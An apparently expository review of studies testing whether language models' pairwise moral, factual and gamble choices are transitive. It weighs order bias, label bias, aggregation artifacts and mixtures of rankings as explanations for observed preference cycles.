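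In all five combinations that reversed, the original ranking agrees with GPT-5.2's original ranking of that block on 17 to 21 pairs, and the reversed ranking is close to its mirror image. The researchers may have happened to list the acts in roughly the order GPT-5.2 ranks them. But this order differs between blocks, so a single list of principles wouldn't be enough.

A recording error would also produce mirror-image rankings. If Grok picked the same act both times, but the analysis credited the reversed answers to the wrong act, a stable ranking would appear to reverse. The error would have to affect only some models, since GPT-5.2's and DeepSeek's rankings match.

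Gemini's pooled ranking is evidence against this explanation too. It is identical to GPT-5.2's, whereas mirror-image answers would largely cancel when pooled and leave a more or less arbitrary ranking. Wasson and colleagues list a public repository containing the raw token probabilities. For any pair, the question could be settled by checking whether Grok's answer changed from "1" to "2" when the acts swapped places.

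### Two readings of the pooled data

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, across all six blocks and both orders. With these averages, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and random utility. GPT-5.2 and Gemini ranked violations of the principles in the same order, from worst to least wrong: physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority and loyalty. DeepSeek's and Grok's rankings were similar.

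They call this an aggregation artifact, meaning averaging created a shared moral hierarchy that the individual sets don't contain. Gemini is the clearest example, because none of its 12 sets satisfied random utility but their average did. They also argue that averaging is unnecessary for language models, since one reading gives the exact probability.

A single reading removes sampling error but leaves position bias in place. Averaging the two orders cancels that bias if it is constant. The bonus model therefore suggests that the pooled ranking is closer to the language model's real preferences than the ranking from any single set, and that the disorder in the separate sets is partly an artifact of presentation order.

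The pooled result doesn't distinguish between these readings because it averages over both the two orders and the blocks. Averaging over the orders compares the same acts with the bias reversed, but averaging over the blocks mixes different acts. Someone who ranks a squirrel's death above a cancelled date need not rank a blow with a ruler above laughter at a forgotten line. Either step could therefore explain a transitive average.

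Averaging only the two orders within each block would distinguish the two explanations. If the resulting 30 sets were mostly transitive, order bias would explain most of the failures. If many still contained cycles, averaging across blocks must have hidden them. Wasson and colleagues don't report this test. Averaging log-odds would be best, because a strong order bias pulls averaged probabilities towards one half.

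Their published rankings partly answer the question. When both orders favour the same act, so does the average. In five of GPT-5.2's blocks and three of DeepSeek's, each order gave a ranking, and the two rankings differed only by swaps of neighbouring acts, with no act in more than one swap. The average must therefore form a ranking too, whichever way the swapped pairs come out.

GPT-5.2's second block supports the interpretation that the violations are artifacts. The model's judgments violate transitivity in both orders for three acts: a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech, a boy comparing a woman to her bulldog, and a former general vowing never to buy American products. DeepSeek's judgments of the same three acts in the same block also violate transitivity in both orders.

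The cycle presumably runs in the same direction each time, because reversing it would require all three pairs to flip, and neither model changed more than three of 21 pairs in any block it ranked twice. If so, averaging the orders would leave the cycle in place, and only mixing the blocks could have removed it from the pooled ranking.

This cycle is also the study's best candidate for a real cyclic preference. A constant position bonus can't produce the same cycle in both orders, and models from two companies show it. But the paper doesn't give the probabilities, so the margins may be tiny, and the researchers used only one wording of the question. The three acts violate authority, emotional care and loyalty, and the same combination of principles accounts for 8 of the study's 39 violating triples.

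Order bias would have to account for more of the results from Grok and Gemini, and the published rankings aren't enough to test whether it does. Passing the random utility test after averaging is weak evidence for either side, because averaging can turn a failure into a pass but not the reverse, and a model whose averages were all exactly one half would pass.

The pooled ranking from GPT-5.2 and Gemini is still close to the human one. Averaged over the six blocks, human ratings of wrongness put the principles in this order: physical care (3.15 out of 5), sanctity (3.13), emotional care (3.00), fairness (2.97), liberty (2.65), authority (2.50) and loyalty (2.10). The models' ranking only swaps emotional care and liberty, so it agrees with the human ranking on 18 of the 21 pairs. A random ranking would agree on at least that many pairs only 1.5% of the time.

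So the averages contain information about how wrong the acts seem, but perhaps little about moral principles. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of the acts varies within each block and that the physical-care act is always rated worse than the loyalty act. A model could put physical care first and loyalty last just by recognising which acts people find worse.

In the paper's results, GPT-5.2's pooled ranking matches the one it gave in both orders in the fourth block, contrary to the paper's claim that the pooled rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' individual sets. DeepSeek's and Grok's pooled rankings each differ by one pair from a ranking the same model gave in that block.

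### Why pooling made Llama 4 less consistent

Llama 4, by contrast, has more violating triples in its pooled data (11 out of 35) than in any of its individual sets (zero to five). Coin flips would produce 8.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so the pooled preferences look no more orderly than chance.

The list of 11 cycles has an entry missing or wrong. Those cycles determine the winners of 19 of the 21 pairs, except that every result could be reversed at once. Whichever way the other two pairs go, at least one more triple is cyclic. A total of 12 cycles would still be within the normal range for coin flips.

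Pooling can create cycles from perfectly transitive sets. *Condorcet's paradox* is the classic case, in which voters who each have a consistent ranking produce a cycle when their preferences are combined. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* uses it to warn psychologists against averaging over people or questions that differ. Wasson and colleagues give an example with probabilities:

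| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Ranking A, B, C |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Ranking B, C, A |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |

Different blocks could serve as the two sets. Llama 4 may rank the principles one way for severe acts and another way for mild ones, and averaging those rankings could produce cycles.

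Llama 4's rankings offer little evidence that this is the whole explanation. In the original order, the model ranked three of the six blocks. These three rankings agree on 14 of the 21 pairs, and a majority vote among them gives a ranking with no cycles. All three put physical care and sanctity above fairness, so they can't be the source of the pooled cycle among those three principles.

Mixing the orders probably contributed to the cycles. In the fifth block, the one Llama 4 ranked both times, the reversed answers contradicted the original ones on 20 of 21 pairs. When two sets of answers nearly cancel, small differences in how strongly position affects each pair can determine which option the average favors. But this can't be the full explanation. Llama 4's pooled data failed the random utility test, which averages close to one half would have passed, so at least some averages must have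 been well away from one half. Averaging the orders within each block would show whether the cycles were present before the blocks were mixed.

In 2016, Davis-Stober and colleagues argued that reported violations of rationality in human choices might come from aggregation. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, defended the violations in their own experiment as real. Averaging may likewise have created violations in Llama 4's results, but it may have hidden them in those of the other four models.

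### An earlier test with gambles

Three members of the same research group had already tested older Llama models and found few violations of transitivity. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) asked ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. They used five sets of five gambles and six wordings of the question. They found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 of 600 tests, ten of them tests of random utility and one a test of weak transitivity. All 11 involved models trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

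Song and colleagues collected ten answers in each order and pooled them before testing for violations, which may explain part of the contrast with the moral study. Pooling also makes the low count of violations hard to interpret, because a model that always chose the first gamble would split every pair 10–10 and so satisfy both conditions. The low count is therefore compatible with models having stable preferences between gambles or having no preferences at all.

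## Moral Machine dilemmas: cycles that one ranking may not explain

A language model could also produce cycles because it has several rankings and switches between them from one answer to the next. Chawla and colleagues proposed this explanation after testing seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four tasks.

The first task asked which of two people to sacrifice. It came from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The other three tasks asked which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, so each model compared 1,225 pairs per task. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, two of which gave the model a role, such as professional comedian. Random letters identified the two items.

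One cycle came from GPT-OSS 20B, a small model by OpenAI. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

### Testing for a single ranking

Chawla and colleagues measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity instead of counting cycles. They first sorted the items by Borda count, the average share of its comparisons that an item wins. The measure is the average amount by which P(i,k) falls short of what the strong condition requires, over all triples i, j and k in that order:

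D = average of max(0, max(P(i,j), P(j,k)) − P(i,k))

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.55, for example, give a shortfall of 0.15.

Even a model with one ranking will show some shortfalls, because a limited number of answers gives only rough probabilities. To estimate how large these shortfalls would be with one ranking, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the chance of choosing i over j from the difference between their Borda counts. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell and gave 50% at a difference of zero. They used this curve to simulate the answers 1,000 times and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one. The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task.

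Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices, whatever the noise. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because it assumes that noise affects every pair in the same way. Suppose a model has one ranking but finds a pregnant woman and a doctor hard to compare. It may choose between them almost at random, yet choose confidently when either is paired with someone ranked between them. That would violate the strong condition without producing a cycle. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish noise that is correlated across comparisons from a mixture of rankings.

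They also say the result rejects random utility models, but they use the term only for models that add independent noise to fixed values. The mixture of rankings they propose instead is itself a random utility model in the broader sense of the term.

### How three rankings make a cycle

Condorcet's paradox, which Ramon Llull had already noticed in the thirteenth century, can also arise within one model if its ranking varies between answers. Suppose GPT-OSS uses three rankings of whom to sacrifice:

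| Ranking, from first to last choice for sacrifice | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Athlete, executive, old woman | 20% |
| Executive, old woman, athlete | 40% |
| Old woman, athlete, executive | 40% |

The first and third rankings put the athlete above the executive, so the model chooses the athlete over the executive 60% of the time. The first and second put the executive above the old woman, so it chooses the executive over her 60% of the time. The second and third put the old woman above the athlete, so it chooses her over the athlete 80% of the time. These majority preferences form the cycle, even though every answer follows a transitive ranking.

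These shares are invented. The three majorities add up to 200%, the most that any mixture of rankings can produce. No mixture could produce majorities of 70%, 70% and 80%, because they add up to 220%.

### How many rankings each model seems to have

To estimate the number of rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own set of values. For each answer, the mixture selects one of these sets at random, then either chooses according to those values or flips a coin. The coin flips allow for language models that say they are picking at random.

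The table gives the effective number of rankings, which accounts for how often the model uses each one. Five rankings used equally often count as five, while three used 59%, 26% and 15% of the time count as about 2.6. An asterisk marks estimates that the fitting procedure didn't reliably converge on.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
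| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

Some of the rankings in the moral task are easy to interpret. Gemma 4 31B's only ranking protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Human answers give three rankings. The largest, with a 59% share, resembles Gemma 4's. The second, with 26%, protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 3 12B's rankings make less sense, and one protects pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

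The factual tasks have right answers, so plural values can't explain why a model would need several rankings there. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its population rankings and 41st in the one it uses most. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. That description is reasonable, but it weakens their interpretation of the moral results, because the mixture model treats factual and moral tasks identically. Finding several rankings therefore doesn't show whether a model holds several moral outlooks or is confused about the cases.

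### Can pairwise choices reveal the rankings?

Recovering a mixture of rankings from pairwise choices is hard because different mixtures can produce the same probabilities. A model that uses the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half will choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, just like a model that chooses at random.

Assuming a Bradley–Terry curve within each ranking only partly helps. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports a proof that two sets of values can almost always be recovered if there are at least five items and the exact probability for every pair is known. Much remains unproved for larger mixtures. In a synthetic test in *MoPLEx* (2026), identifying three or four groups from pairwise comparisons worked no better than random guessing.

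Chawla and colleagues had more success when they generated artificial data from their own model and tried to recover its settings. They report good recovery for up to four rankings and worse recovery for five, but their published tests used one, two, three and five rankings, so the claim about four is an extrapolation. The highest estimates in the table, 4.89 and 4.86, are close to the maximum of five, where the method was least reliable.

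As a stronger test, the researchers set aside a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture and a single ranking to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The mixture did at least as well as the single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. This suggests that many of the irregularities come from the items and not just from accidents of particular pairs.

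The gains were small or absent for jokes and populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the models using close to one ranking there. But in the table, four of the seven models used more than two rankings for populations, and the extra rankings added little for those four.

The comparison also left out some simpler models. The single-ranking models it tested had no term for order and didn't allow for some items being harder to compare than others. Order bias distorts the size of the pooled shares even when it cancels out of the ranking, and a mixture might predict such data better just because it is more flexible. Chawla and colleagues mention adding order to the model as a possible improvement.

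In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture used a single ranking, yet the choices still violated the strong condition by more than the simulations predicted. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4's excess shortfall was 0.033, larger than GPT-OSS's 0.026, although the mixture used one ranking for Gemma 4 and nearly four for GPT-OSS. Having several rankings therefore can't fully explain the violations.

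### Several coherent outlooks or one unstable agent?

If the mixture explanation is right and a model switches between rankings, whether its cycles count as inconsistency depends partly on what the model is.

Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts". The model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from annotators who may judge the same comparison differently. On this view, a cycle in the model's pooled answers is no more irrational than a cycle among voters, and averaging those answers hides outlooks that different users might endorse.

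Regenwetter and colleagues make a similar argument about people: someone can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having an intransitive preference. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* recommends that researchers abandon this condition as a model of transitive preferences, because it confuses intransitive preferences with changing ones. One study applied the mixture model to patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe and reported the result in its title, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*.

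The opposing view treats the model as a single decision-maker. Song and colleagues call a decision-maker rational only if one set of values fits its choices. They found that 20 language models' preferences between gambles changed with the wording and the record of earlier choices, and concluded that the models lack stable values. In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, Nottingham similarly distinguishes strong preferences, which persist across wordings and contexts, from weak ones, which appear only as averages over many trials. A majority preference produced by a mixture may be weak in this sense.

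A money pump shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 80% of the time, as in the three-ranking example. The model starts with C. A trader offers to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, charging a cent per swap and repeating each offer until the model accepts.

If the model draws a new ranking for each offer, the trader needs about 4.6 offers on average to bring it back to C with three cents less, even though each answer follows a transitive ranking. If the model keeps one ranking for the whole conversation, it always refuses at least one of the trades. A model that flips coins would also lose three cents, after six offers on average, so the loss shows that the model's choices are unstable but doesn't show that its values are cyclic.

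The two views therefore predict different behavior within a conversation. A model with several coherent outlooks might keep to one of them throughout. Chawla and colleagues can't test this because their data don't link answers across questions.

Song and colleagues gave twelve models a record of their ten most recent choices before each new question. The models' choices became less consistent, which suggests that the record did not help them keep to one ranking. The average number of sets that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 out of 30 to 11.1, and the number that fitted a mixture of rankings fell from 26.4 to 16.7.

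This is evidence against the idea that models settle into one outlook, at least for gambles. But the record changed from question to question, and the results varied widely with question order, so the models may have been reacting to the record itself.

Chawla and colleagues suggest checking the reasoning that models write before answering. If the rankings reflect different outlooks, the reasoning should mention different considerations when the answers follow different rankings, such as vulnerability in one case and social status in another.

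### Do the controls rule out order bias?

Chawla and colleagues argue that neither the wording nor the order of the items explains the violations, but each of their two sets of results controls for only one of these.

The main analysis pools both orders equally. A constant order bias can't break strong stochastic transitivity in such data, so it can't be the only cause of the violations. But the pooled data also mix four wordings, and a model whose ranking changes with the wording could produce violations for that reason.

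The researchers therefore repeated the test separately for each wording and order. They still found excess violations in all eight conditions for every model and task, so mixing wordings can't be the only cause either. But when the order is fixed, a constant bias can break the strong condition by itself, as shown earlier.

A model with a separate ranking for each wording and a constant order bias would fail the first test because of the wordings and the second because of the order bias. Averaging the two orders within each wording would control for both wording and order. The paper's appendix describes how to average the orders but reports no results from doing so.

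Gemma 4's moral choices are consistent with order bias. The mixture found a single ranking when the orders were pooled, but the violations appeared when each order was tested separately. A constant order bias would produce this pattern, but so could differences between pairs that the mixture didn't capture.

The factual tasks provide a better control than Chawla and colleagues point out. They sorted the isotopes from longest half-life to shortest, and they seem to have sorted the cities by size too. If so, the larger city always came first in one fixed order and second in the other. If a model represents the sizes accurately, a constant order bias must favour the larger city in one of these two orders. In that order, the model chooses the larger city with probability σ(g + b), where g is the gap and b is the size of the bias. This probability still rises with g, so the strong condition should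 hold there.

Yet Gemma 4, whose estimated values for the cities closely followed their populations, showed violations in both. A constant order bias can't explain this unless the model also got some of the populations wrong. The effect was small, with an excess of 0.0035 in the condition where it was weakest. This argument is much weaker for half-lives, because some models' estimates of them are poor, and it doesn't apply to the moral dilemmas or jokes, which have no correct order.

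Order bias can also vary between pairs, and it can then break the strong condition even when both orders count equally. The paper doesn't report how often each model chose the first item, so the amount of bias is hard to judge. Related models do show some bias. In *PerSo* (2026), twelve of fifteen models chose the first of two options 45% to 58% of the time, but the other three, Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek-V3, chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

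### The letters

The letters that identified the items may be a bigger problem. According to the paper's introduction, the results hold after controlling for label bias, but the appendix describes the necessary check only as something researchers could do. A model that chose only by letter would form cycles in about 25% of triples, and because each pair keeps its two letters throughout, each of these cycles would reappear in all eight conditions.

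Models do have such preferences. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to choose among meaningless labels such as "ZK" and "RV", after telling them the labels carried no information. The choices were significantly uneven in 199 of 363 tests, each covering one model, task and set of labels. One version of Cohere's Command model chose "RV" in 47 of 48 answers, even though the label's place in the list kept changing. Models can also prefer single letters. Most models tested in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) favoured option "C".

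A preference for certain letters can't explain why the mixture predicted unseen pairs better than a single ranking did. Each pair got its own random letters, so such a preference in one pair doesn't help predict the choice in another. But it could account for some of the violations, including those that remained when the fitted mixture had only one ranking.

The largest excesses in the moral task, from 0.078 to 0.092 for DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Qwen 3.6 and OLMo, are still unexplained. Several rankings, unequal order biases, option letters, pairs that are unusually hard to compare and real cyclic preferences could all contribute. The published averages aren't enough to tell how much each one matters.

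### What would make a firm case

Firm evidence of real inconsistency would be a cycle that neither order bias nor a mixture of rankings can explain. The same three items should form the same cycle in both presentation orders, with large margins on all three pairs, and the cycle should reappear in new answers when the wording and option letters change.

Chawla and colleagues report the average size of the violations in each condition but not which triples produced them, so different triples could be responsible in each order. They also don't say whether GPT-OSS's cycle appeared in both orders. In their appendix, they say they will report results for the weak condition, which would show whether there were more cycles than expected, but the published table leaves them out.

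A mixture of rankings could explain the cycle unless the margins are large enough for the three majorities to add up to more than 200%. Of GPT-OSS's three preferences, Chawla and colleagues describe only one as strong, the preference for sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. They regard a mixture of rankings as a possible explanation for such cycles, so they don't present this cycle as evidence of cyclic values.

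Even if each majority were 70%, the researchers would need about 170 independent answers per pair for the total of 210% to be significantly above the limit. The paper doesn't say how many times the models answered each question.

Fifty people make 19,600 triples, and a model that chose at random within each pair would produce about 4,900 cycles among them, so one striking example is not surprising. If researchers searched all the triples and strictly corrected for the number of possible cycles, they would need about 1,400 answers per pair instead of 170. They would need far fewer answers if they picked one promising cycle and tested it again with new answers.

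The four wordings offer some replication of the overall result, but they differ only slightly, and no specific cycle was retested. Research on people shows why replication matters. Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices between gambles in 1969, but *Risky decision making* notes that a mixture of transitive preferences could have produced his data and that later attempts to replicate the pattern failed.

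GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 showed the same cycle in Wasson and colleagues' moral comparisons. This cycle probably meets the first condition, but its margins and its stability across wordings are unknown.

### Cycles with a known cause

Song and colleagues found a more systematic pattern using Tversky's gambles and similar ones. Each set has five gambles, ranging from a lower chance of a larger prize to a higher chance of a smaller one. In one set, the first gamble is a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and the last is an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Tversky proposed that people choose the larger prize when the chances of winning are close, but the better chance when the difference is large. People following this rule prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on, but prefer the last to the first, which makes a cycle.

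The 20 language models produced 330 cycles in 6,000 triples, 222 in the direction that Tversky's rule predicts and 108 in the other. Qwen 3 30B produced 54 cycles in the predicted direction out of 300 triples. Song and colleagues averaged the exact answer probabilities from both orders, so neither a constant order bias nor sampling error explains these cycles. The gambles were written in six ways, but the totals don't show how often the same cycle recurred across them.

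Most models' choices fitted a mixture of rankings in most of the 30 combinations of gambles and formats, so most of their cycles must have been within the limit of 200%. The main exception was Gemma 3 27B, whose choices fitted a mixture in only five or six combinations, though choices can fail to fit a mixture without forming a cycle.

Song and colleagues don't report whether any cycle exceeded the limit. The models are open-weight and the code is public, so researchers could check by adding the three probabilities for each cycle. They could then test the cycles with the largest sums using new wordings.
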